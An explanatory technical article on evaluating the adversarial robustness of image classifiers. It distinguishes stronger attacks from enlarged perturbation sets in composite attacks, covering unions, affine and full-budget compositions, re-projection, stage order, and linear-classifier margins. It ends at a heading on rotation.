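# Telling a stronger attack from a larger threat model in composite robustness evaluation

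## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

Robust accuracy, the usual measure of an image classifier's adversarial robustness, is the share of test images the model still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one, within stated limits, to cause a mistake. A model may label 94% of ordinary test images correctly but only 75% after an attack. The 75% depends on the model, the limits, and how well the attacker searched within them.

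Some researchers combine several kinds of change, such as a rotation followed by faint pixel noise, into one composite attack, and report that robust accuracy falls further. This may happen because the composite attack searches the permitted changes better, which means the earlier figure was too high. It may also happen because the combination permits changes that the earlier evaluation did not, and then the earlier figure may have been right for the limits it used.

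### Classifiers, budgets and threat models

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here an image written as a list of numbers, gives each possible class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, often with changes too faint for a person to notice.

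Researchers limit how much an attack may alter an input, most commonly with an ℓp norm, which measures the size of a list of changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length (the square root of the sum of squares), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. All inputs within a distance ε of the original form an ℓp ball, and ε is the attacker's budget.

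The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each value by up to 8. A pixel with red 100, green 150 and blue 4 can take red values from 92 to 108, green values from 142 to 158 and blue values from 0 to 12, since nothing goes below 0. Every other pixel can change by up to the same amount at the same time. With an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, the attacker can instead concentrate the whole change on a few pixels and alter those drastically.

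The perturbation set contains every changed version of an input that the attacker may produce. Examples include an ℓp ball, all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees, and unions or mixtures of balls with rotations.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The perturbation set specifies only the capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular error. A malware writer, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gains nothing from the opposite mistake. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model with its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The guidelines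 advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle from cryptography.

### True and measured robust accuracy

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model predicts on input $x$, $y$ for the correct class, and $S(x)$ for the perturbation set around $x$. Over $n$ test inputs, the true robust accuracy is

$$\mathrm{RA}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big].$$

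The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model labels every permitted version of it correctly.

Nobody can check all the versions. For a CIFAR-10 image with no values near 0 or 255, a budget of 8/255 allows 17 whole-number levels for each of 3,072 values, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2021) that computing robust accuracy exactly for ℓp balls is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no efficient general method is known.

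Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that looks for one altered version of each input that the model gets wrong. A common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used both to train and to test its models. PGD starts from a random point in the ball and takes perhaps 40 or 100 small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that increases the error and brings any value that has left the ball back inside. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single large step.

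Suppose an attack $A$ returns some permitted version $A(x)$ of each input. The measured robust accuracy is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RA}}(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big]\ \ge\ \mathrm{RA}(S).$$

The inequality holds because the lowest value over a set cannot exceed the value at any one of its members. A wrong prediction on a permitted image proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed a permitted image that the model misclassifies. Any attack that stays inside the set therefore gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, whose tightness depends on the attack.

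Lower bounds require a mathematical certificate that no permitted change can alter the prediction. Croce and colleagues note that certificates often underestimate robustness badly, especially for models not trained with certification in mind. Occasionally the lower bound nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. One model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and its developers reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) lowered this to 93.96% with stronger attacks. The true figure must lie in the remaining gap of 0.64 points.

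Most models have no such certificate, and their measured figure can be far above the truth for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein divided all the output scores of a CIFAR-10 model by a constant. This changes neither the model's predictions nor its true robust accuracy, because the order of the scores stays the same. But the original scores were so extreme that the gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel value, which left PGD with no direction to follow. After the division, the same attack on the same set gave a much more accurate estimate.

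### The standard test on a fixed set

To make such failures rarer, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that run separately on the same input and within the same ball. The ensemble succeeds if any one of them does. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and try to maximise different measures of the model's error. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

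Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models at the budgets they list for each. The measured accuracy was below the published figure for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain a small discrepancy but is unlikely to explain one of 40 points.

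Attack success should be counted input by input, because some attacks fool a model on images where the strongest single attack fails. On another CIFAR-10 model, whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy, the strongest attack in AutoAttack left 20.44% of images correctly labelled, and the whole ensemble left 18.50%. Croce and colleagues later restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of once and got 7.40%, so even the ensemble's figure had been too high.

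They also made AutoAttack the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of ℓ∞ 8/255 and ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ℓ∞ 4/255 for the much larger ImageNet. RobustBench excludes models with random behaviour, zero gradients or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard attack tests those reliably. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists that figure too. RobustBench is still the field's reference point. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models in its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind.

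### Two ways for the figure to fall

When the set of allowed perturbations is fixed, a better attack moves measured robust accuracy down towards its true value but can never push it below. The search effect is the part of a drop in accuracy that comes from this improvement in the attack. The number of PGD steps or restarts is part of the search, not the set. Carlini and colleagues remark that few reasonable threat models would let an attacker compute 100 steps but forbid 1,000.

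Enlarging the set changes the true figure itself. If every member of $S(x)$ also belongs to $T(x)$, then

$$\mathrm{RA}(T)\le \mathrm{RA}(S),$$

since a model that labels every version in $T(x)$ correctly has also labelled every version in $S(x)$ correctly. The two sides are equal when the added versions fool the model only on inputs that it had already lost. The set effect is the part of a fall that comes from allowing more inputs.

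The MNIST results from Mądry's group show how similar the two effects look in reported accuracy. *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited anyone to attack a network trained by the group's method. The rules let each pixel change by at most 0.3 on a grey scale from 0 to 1. The first four rows below come from the challenge's white-box leaderboard. The last row follows from arithmetic that both Carlini and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues mention. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat mid-grey, so any classifier can only guess among ten digits.

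| What the attacker does | Accuracy left | Limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 96.36% | 0.3 |
| 100 steps of PGD | 92.52% | 0.3 |
| 100 steps of PGD, 50 random restarts | 89.62% | 0.3 |
| Best submission, August 2021 | 88.00% | 0.3 |
| Paint every image mid-grey | about 10% | 0.5 |

The grey paint involves no search and no knowledge of the model, but without the right-hand column, the table would look like a list of steadily stronger attacks with the grey paint as the strongest. The 10% also doesn't bound the network's true accuracy at 0.3, which could be anything up to 88.00%.

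True robust accuracy cannot rise when the set of allowed perturbations grows, but measured accuracy can, because the attack may search the larger set less well. Carlini and colleagues recommend routinely checking whether the attack success rate, here the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds, ever drops as the budget increases. If it does, the attack probably has a flaw.

### Ensembles and composite attacks

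A composite attack applies several attacks or transformations to the same input, together or in sequence, so that their changes add up, whereas an ensemble runs each attack separately on the original input. Suppose a toy classifier labels an image correctly as long as one pixel's red value stays below 112. The value starts at 100, and two different attacks can each move it by up to 8. In an ensemble, neither attack can push the value past 108, so the label stays correct. In a composite attack, the second attack starts where the first stopped, so the value goes from 100 to 108 to 116 and the label flips, even though neither attack searches any better than before. If the evaluator adds re-projection, which limits the total change to 8 from the original, the value returns to 108 and the label is correct again.

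Published terminology does not always distinguish the two. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds ensembles the way AutoAttack does, but also uses the word "ensembling" for CAA, a 2021 method by Mao and colleagues that connects attacks in series. A reader who sees "ensemble" in a results table therefore has to check whether each attack started from the original image.

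### An attack from outside the set

An early case concerns the MNIST defence from the same group, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017), Sharma and Chen later attacked this model with the elastic-net method, which keeps the ℓ1 size of the change small and so tends to produce large changes to a few pixels. They stated that they were relaxing the 0.3 limit, and observed that the limit discourages attacks that do not optimise for ℓ∞ distortion. The elastic-net attack then produced transferable adversarial examples, meaning examples made against one model that also fool another, with high average ℓ∞ distortion.

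None of this contradicts the claim about changes of up to 0.3, which held up well. Between November 2017 and August 2021, outside researchers lowered the leaderboard figure from 89.62% to 88.00%, a difference of 162 digits out of 10,000. The organisers closed the challenge in May 2022. Mądry and colleagues had themselves plotted a sharp drop in accuracy shortly beyond 0.3. Sharma and Chen questioned ℓ∞ as the sole measure of visual distortion, because their altered digits looked little different despite high ℓ∞ distortion. That is a fair objection to the choice of perturbation set, but it doesn't change the accuracy measured on that set.

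The 2019 guidelines made this a general rule, and a footnote cites Sharma and Chen's work as an example of research that explicitly goes beyond a defence's threat model. If developers promise robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, Carlini and colleagues write, an adversarial example of another kind is useful research because it may show that the defence has limited practical value, but it "is not a break". They want every defence paper to state its threat model because a claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For the same reason, they accept comparisons between defences only under a shared threat model. They were writing in February 2019, a year before AutoAttack, and expected their checklist of common errors to go out of date.

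The rule covers only what the developers claimed. When they claim that a defence improves robustness in general, the guidelines recommend also testing it against rotations, translations, common image corruptions and random noise. An example from outside any single ball is then legitimate evidence against the claim.

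## Which inputs can a composite attack reach?

To judge a composite result, a reader has to know which images the attack could have produced, and short descriptions rarely specify them. For example, "robust to noise and rotation" can mean that the attacker picks one of the two for each image, splits a single budget between them, or applies both in full.

### Union, affine combination and full-budget composition

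Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the sets of changes that two separate budgets permit. For example, if the first budget is ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, $B_1$ is the ℓ∞ ball of that radius.

In a union of sets, the attacker picks one kind of change for each image and may use its full budget, but cannot mix the two:

$$S_{\cup}(x)=\{x+r:\ r\in B_1\ \text{or}\ r\in B_2\}.$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst change for each input from a union of perturbation sets. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against the union of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and an ℓ1 ball of radius 12. An ensemble that runs one attack in each ball searches this union.

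In an affine combination, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced, the attacker may mix the two kinds of change but must divide one budget between them:

$$S_{\mathrm{aff}}(x)=\{x+\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2:\ r_1\in B_1,\ r_2\in B_2,\ 0\le\beta\le 1\}.$$

With Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets and β = 0.3, the attacker can combine noise of 0.009 per value with a further ℓ1 change of 8.4.

The meaning of 30% of a rotation or shift is less obvious. In their theoretical model, Tramèr and Boneh count the positions to which the transformation can move a pixel, and scale that number. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction reach 7 × 7 = 49 positions, so a 30% share leaves about 15. If they had scaled the distance instead, the attacker could shift the image by at most 0.9 pixels in each direction. Two papers could therefore both report a 30% share and mean very different sets of inputs.

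In a full-budget composition, the attacker applies both changes to the same image, each at its full budget. For two norm balls, this gives their Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of one member of $B_1$ and one member of $B_2$:

$$S_{+}(x)=\{x+r_1+r_2:\ r_1\in B_1,\ r_2\in B_2\}.$$

A rotation is not simply an addition of bounded noise, so its composition needs another description. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, write $T(x;\theta,a,b)$ for the image after a rotation by θ and shifts by $a$ and $b$ pixels. They then put an ℓ∞ ball around every such image:

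$$S_{\circ}(x)=\{x':\ \|x'-T(x;\theta,a,b)\|_\infty\le\epsilon,\ |\theta|\le\theta_{\max},\ |a|\le a_{\max},\ |b|\le b_{\max}\}.$$

Here the noise budget is measured from the rotated image, not from the original. To search this set, Rowe and colleagues tried every combination of 12 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, then ran a noise attack from the worst of the 300 transformed images. The grid is only part of the search, since the set also includes every angle and shift between the grid points. The interpolation rule, which fills in a pixel whose colour comes from a point between old pixels, is part of the set's definition. Rowe and colleagues regard the affine version as an unreasonable limit on the attacker, since people cannot tell whether noise has been added to their rotated images.

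### Which sets contain which

For norm balls, the three sets are nested:

$$S_{\cup}(x)\subseteq S_{\mathrm{aff}}(x)\subseteq S_{+}(x).$$

The affine set contains the union because setting β to 1 or 0 gives one of the two pure attacks. The full-budget composition contains the affine set because scaling a change down keeps it inside its norm ball, so $\beta r_1$ and $(1-\beta)r_2$ each stay within their full budgets. The full-budget composition is at most twice as large as the affine set in any direction, because half of any $r_1+r_2$ is an affine combination with β = 1/2.

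If both balls use the same norm, the union and the affine set are both just the larger ball, while the full-budget composition is a ball whose radius is the sum of the two radii. If the norms differ, all three sets can differ a great deal. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares the union of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball with its convex hull, and derives exact formulas for the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside each. The convex hull is the smallest set that contains the union and the straight line between any two of its own points. For two norm balls, it equals the affine set. For inputs with 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, the ball inside the convex hull can have up to 5.3 times the radius of the ball inside the union.

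For Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and ℓ1 budget of 12, the formulas give the largest ℓ2 ball a radius of 0.22 inside the union and 0.60 inside the affine set. Inside the full-budget composition, the radius is 1.20, the most that the factor of two permits. The affine attacker can therefore make every change within Maini and colleagues' separate ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but an attacker limited to the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls cannot. These radii ignore the limits of the pixel range. The table lists them alongside the effect of two ℓ∞ budgets on one pixel.

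| Set | Range of a pixel that starts at 100, with two ℓ∞ budgets of 8 | Radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside, with ℓ∞ 0.03 and ℓ1 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 92 to 108 | 0.22 |
| Affine combination | 92 to 108 | 0.60 |
| Full-budget composition | 84 to 116 | 1.20 |

Composition also adds new images when one of the components is not additive noise. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, treat a threat model as a function $t$ that takes a set of images and returns all their permitted versions. Their composite threat model is $t_L\circ\cdots\circ t_1$, where each function applies to every image the previous one could produce. They combine ℓ∞ noise with a flow attack, which changes the point from which each pixel takes its colour. In a flat background, neighbouring pixels look alike, so only noise can alter the image there. At a sharp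 edge, flow can replace a dark pixel with a light one, a much larger change than the noise budget permits. Neither attack alone can produce an image with both changes.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) prove a similar result for noise and a uniform brightness change in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker may change each pixel of a greyscale image by up to $\epsilon_1$ and may multiply all pixels by the same factor between $1-\epsilon_2$ and $1+\epsilon_2$, where $\epsilon_2$ is larger than $\epsilon_1$. If the image has at least two pixels and one of them is brighter than $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_2$, the composition reaches images that neither attack reaches alone. Suppose $\epsilon_1$ is 0.03, $\epsilon_2$ is 0.1, and two pixels both have the value 0.5. Multiplying by 1.1 raises both to 0.55, and noise can then change them to 0.58 and 0.52. Noise alone cannot raise a pixel from 0.5 to 0.58,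 and multiplication alone keeps equal pixels equal.

A composite set contains its single components only if every other component has a setting that leaves the image unchanged. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) gives each component an interval for its strength. On CIFAR-10, the intervals are −10 to 10 degrees for rotation, −0.2 to 0.2 for brightness, 0.7 to 1.3 for contrast and saturation, and −π to π for hue, together with ℓ∞ noise of up to 8/255. All of them include the setting that changes nothing, which is 1 for contrast and saturation and 0 for the rest. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes a do-nothing attack in its pool, so a search over long chains also covers shorter chains and single attacks.

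Suppose an evaluator sets the contrast interval to 1.1 to 1.3 instead. Every composite image has raised contrast, so the set excludes the original image and most images that differ from it only by noise. If raised contrast helps the model, its true robust accuracy can be higher under the composite threat model than under noise alone. The inequality between the two accuracies is no longer guaranteed, because neither set contains the other. The evaluator can restore it by including the noise-only images in the composite set.

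### Two stages on one pixel, and re-projection

A chain of additive attacks becomes a full-budget composition whenever each stage measures its budget from its own input. In the toy example of the previous section, two ℓ∞ stages of 8/255 each stayed within their limit but together moved a pixel from 100 to 116, a total change of 16/255. With $n$ such stages, the total change can reach $8n/255$.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) examines a PGD attack that ran in several rounds and exceeded its perturbation limit. PGD enforced the limit of 8/255 within each round, but every round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. By the fourth round, the total change had reached about 30.54/255, close to the 32/255 given by $8n/255$ for $n = 4$ rounds.

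Re-projection prevents this by pulling the accumulated change back inside one global limit around the original image. Mao and colleagues do it between every two consecutive attacks in their norm-bounded chains. For an ℓ∞ limit ε, it takes four steps after each stage:

1. Subtract the original image $x_0$ from the current image $x_k$, to get the accumulated change.
2. Cut every entry of that change to the range from −ε to ε.
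3. Add the result to $x_0$, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
4. Pass this image to the next stage.

Leaving aside the pixel range, the whole operation is

$$x_k\ \leftarrow\ x_0+\mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}(x_k-x_0).$$

In the example, this cuts the accumulated change from 16 to 8, so the pixel ends at 108. For other norms, the evaluator replaces the accumulated change with the permitted change nearest to it in straight-line distance, as Maini and colleagues describe for PGD. In an ℓ2 ball, this means shrinking every entry by the same factor. If the change has length 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, each entry shrinks to 62.5% of its size.

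A chain with re-projection can reach only images in the original ball, and it can reach all of them if one stage covers the ball and the others can do nothing. Adding stages therefore improves only the search. In Mao and colleagues' ℓ∞ search, for example, each stage can use one of six attacks or do nothing, with one of eight magnitudes and one of eight step counts. A three-stage chain then has (8 × 8 × 7)³, or about 90 million, possible settings, all limited to the same ball.

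The evaluator has to check for success after the last re-projection. The toy classifier is wrong at 116 but not at 108. If the evaluator records the result before then, the success rate includes an image from outside the set.

Re-projecting a rotated or shifted image around the original image makes little sense. A one-pixel shift across an edge between black and white changes a pixel value by 255, and re-projection to 8/255 would reduce that change to 8. For their unrestricted attacks, which include spatial changes, Mao and colleagues set ε to 1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so the limit has no effect. An evaluator who wants bounded noise on a rotated image can re-project around the rotated image instead, which gives the set that Rowe and colleagues define.

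### The order of the stages

In a sequence of transformations, each component works on the output of the one before. Hsiung and colleagues write the order as a permutation π of the $n$ components:

$$x'=t_{\pi(n)}\big(\cdots t_{\pi(2)}(t_{\pi(1)}(x))\cdots\big).$$

With a fixed order, the attacker chooses only the strength of each component. If the attacker can also choose the order π, the perturbation set is the union of the sets for all possible orders.

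If a pixel has the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplying it by a contrast factor of 1.2 gives 0.60, and then adding 0.1 for brightness gives 0.70. Adding the brightness first gives 0.60, and then multiplying by the contrast factor gives 0.72, because the factor also multiplies the added brightness. In general, contrast $c$ followed by brightness $b$ gives $cx+b$, while the reverse order gives $cx+cb$.

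This difference alone does not prove that the two orders reach different sets. An attacker who has to adjust contrast first can also get 0.72, by adding 0.12 instead of 0.1. The sets differ at the limits of the budgets. With Hsiung and colleagues' intervals, the pixel can reach at most 0.85 if contrast comes first and 0.91 if brightness comes first. But at the lowest contrast factor, 0.7, the attacker can shift the image's brightness by up to 0.2 if contrast comes first and by only 0.14 if it comes last. Neither set contains the other, and an attacker who can choose the order can reach every input in both.

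Hsiung and colleagues' full attack has six components: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and ℓ∞ noise. They can be applied in 6! = 720 orders, and an attacker who can choose the order can reach every image that any of those orders can reach. Many orders reach largely the same images, so this union is far less than 720 times as large as the set one order reaches. But it contains each of those sets, so the true robust accuracy under a free order can be no higher than under any fixed one. *CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), a browser demonstration of composite attacks, includes a panel of sliders that uses only one of the 720 orders: noise, hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, then rotation.

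The effect of the noise's position in the sequence can be calculated exactly. If noise comes before contrast, a contrast factor of 1.3 also multiplies the noise, so a budget of 8/255 can become as much as 10.4/255 in the final image. Brightness shifts don't magnify noise, and neither does rotation with bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as an average of its neighbours. If an attacker adds noise and then rotates the image, the result is still within 8/255 of the rotated original, so an attacker who rotates first and adds noise last can also reach it. But adding noise before rotation can't reach every image that adding it afterwards can, because the averaging smooths out fine noise. Brightness behaves similarly once pixels reach the limit of their range. Added brightness can turn a pixel white and erase earlier noise, but noise added last can still darken that pixel.

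These containments fit with Hsiung and colleagues' finding that most models do worse when noise comes last, although the order also affects how well their attack's search works.

### Silent enlargements

Two evaluations can list the same budgets and still differ in which images an attack can reach, because that also depends on small choices in the code.

The inputs a composite attack can reach depend partly on whether a component may appear twice. Mao and colleagues' chains can repeat an attack, whereas Hsiung and colleagues use each component once. Without a global limit, two rotations of up to 10 degrees can add up to 20 degrees, and two contrast factors of 1.3 multiply to 1.69. Different components can also overlap. Hsiung and colleagues' brightness limit of 0.2 is 51 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, and ℓ∞ noise can raise every pixel by another 8, so together they can brighten an image by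 59 levels.

Jordan and colleagues combine rotations with flow and mention that a rotation within its own limit may break the flow limit near the image border. Their CIFAR-10 budgets allow rotations of up to 7.5 degrees, which move the corner pixels by about 2 pixels along each axis, while the flow limit is 1.6 pixels. When the attack applies both, the corners can move more than twice as far as the flow limit alone allows.

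The inputs an attack can reach also depend on when the code clips values to the valid pixel range. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 240 and 210, and the attack adds 51 for brightness and then multiplies by 0.7 for contrast. If the code clips after each stage, as Hsiung and colleagues' formulas do, both pixels become 255 and then 178.5, and the difference between them is gone. If the code clips only at the end, they become 203.7 and 182.7. Clipping after each stage therefore lets the attacker erase detail in bright areas in a way that clipping only at the end does not.

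Rounding causes smaller differences. Attacks usually compute with fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers. The attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) ignores this at first, then rounds each value to the nearest whole number. If rounding spoils the attack, a further search changes one pixel value at a time to repair it. The reported success rates always include rounding. *DMS* (2024) points out that software may instead round up or drop the decimals. If the original image has whole-number values and the budget is 8/255, none of these methods can take a value outside the ball, because the limits are also whole numbers. But a resized image might have an original value of 100.6, which the attack may raise to 108.6. That rounds to 109, a change of 8.4 levels, which exceeds the budget of 8.

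The same thing happens when ε is not a whole number of levels. Some papers shorten 8/255 (about 0.0314) to ε = 0.031. A budget of 0.031 equals 7.905 levels, so a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 107.905. Rounding gives 108, just outside the stated ball. If an evaluator requires whole numbers within 0.031, each value can move by at most 7 levels, which leaves 15 possible values instead of the 17 that 8/255 allows. Maini and colleagues' radius of 0.03 equals 7.65 levels and has the same effect.

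For a model that accepts fractional values, 0.031 is only about 1% smaller than 8/255, and the effect on accuracy is probably small. But the smaller budget always favours the defence, and a ranking may separate two models by a fraction of a point. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they listed three CIFAR-10 models with ε = 0.031 separately from the 25 with 8/255. RobustBench ranks such models with the others but marks them with a note. The attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* use each defence's own ε, which avoids attacking a model at a larger budget than its developers claimed.

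An evaluator can rule out most of these ambiguities by writing the whole set down as conditions on the finished image. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) does this for a set with three limits:

$$C(x,E,b)=\Big\{\delta:\ x+\delta\in[0,1]^D,\ |\delta_i|\le E_i,\ \tfrac{1}{D}\|\delta\|_1\le b\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, $E_i$ is the largest change to value $i$, and $b$ limits the average change to 4/255. The attack also uses importance scores to decide where to use the budget, but these affect only which members of the set the optimiser tends to find. Given the original image, anyone can check a finished adversarial image against the three conditions without knowing how many stages produced it or their order.

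## When does a larger perturbation set lower a model's accuracy?

A larger perturbation set lowers a model's true robust accuracy only if it causes errors on inputs that the model classified correctly under every perturbation in the smaller set. A full-budget composition can therefore be far larger than the union of its parts and leave accuracy unchanged. Whether accuracy falls depends on the model as well as the set. For a linear classifier, one can calculate the effect of each set by hand.

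### The cost of a norm ball

A linear classifier for two classes computes a score

$$s(x)=w^{\top}x+b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per input value and $b$ is a constant. It predicts the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative. Take an input of the first class with a positive score. A change δ moves the score by $w^{\top}\delta$, and over an ℓp ball of radius ε the largest drop the attacker can cause is

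$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(-w^{\top}\delta\big)=\epsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1.$$

$\|w\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, so the drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best by changing only the value with the largest absolute weight, so the drop is ε times that absolute weight. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, uses the same duality to calculate the distance from an input to the decision boundary, which is the score divided by $\|w\|_q$. With more than two classes, the calculation applies to the score difference between the predicted class and each other class. The label cannot change if every difference exceeds the largest drop the attacker can cause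 in it, as *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves for ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

Suppose the weights are (3, 1, 1, 1) and $b$ is −1.6, so the input (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) has a score of 2. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 and an ℓ1 budget of 0.4.

| What the attacker may do | Largest drop in the score | Score left |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ change of 0.2 | 0.2 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.2 | 0.8 |
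| ℓ1 change of 0.4 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Union of the two | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Affine combination, any β | β × 1.2 + (1 − β) × 1.2 = 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Full-budget composition | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 | −0.4 |

The input survives the union and every affine split, but the composition flips it by taking the first value to 0 and the others to 0.4. Either attack alone already flips an input with a score of 1, and none of these attacks flips an input with a score of 3. The set effect of the composition is therefore the share of test inputs whose score, counted in favour of the correct class, lies between 1.2 and 2.4. If no test input has a score in that range, the composition doesn't lower accuracy, even though it doubles how far the attacker can move the score.

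### Mixtures of norm balls

The rows for the union and the affine combination are equal because, as Tramèr and Boneh prove, the two attackers cause the same error rate for any linear classifier and any two norm balls. The effect of an affine change on the score is a weighted average of the effects of its two parts, each at full budget. That average cannot be lower than the lower of the two effects, which the union attacker could achieve by using only the part that produces it. The proof extends to models that are linear within the two balls around each data point.

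Croce and Hein reach the same conclusion geometrically. A linear classifier divides the input space into two halves. If the union lies in one half, so does every line segment between two of its points, and therefore its convex hull.

The few-pixel attack is an extreme case of a perturbation set that can be enlarged without changing a linear model's lowest score. The attacker may change at most $t$ pixels, each by any amount within the pixel range. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, derive the convex hull of this set and show that a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over both. Suppose three pixels start at 0 and can range from −1 to 1, with $t=2$. The set consists of three flat squares and has no volume, while its hull fills five sixths of the cube and contains images in which all three pixels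 have changed. If every weight is 1, the lowest score is −2 over both the set and its hull, but −3 over the whole cube.

The hull also explains why adding a third norm may not lower accuracy. For any list of weights, $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, so a linear classifier that withstands an ℓ∞ radius $\epsilon_\infty$ and an ℓ1 radius $\epsilon_1$ also withstands an ℓ2 radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$. This radius matches Croce and Hein's exact formula whenever $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$ is a whole number. In the example above, it is 0.28, and an ℓ2 change of that size lowers the margin by 0.98, less than the 1.2 from the other two attacks. With Maini and colleagues' budgets, it is 0.60, as in the previous section, so adding their ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 doesn't lower a linear classifier's accuracy.

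Networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, are piecewise linear. Croce and Hein extend the guarantee to these networks by measuring the distance from each input to the nearest decision boundary and to the nearest border between linear pieces. Within both distances, the hull argument holds exactly. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses it as a rule of thumb at larger distances, and so trains networks only on the two extreme norms, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The rule matters only if neither ball contains the other. For CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the ℓ1 radius must therefore be below 96.38, and it is usually 12.

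### Why rotation is different

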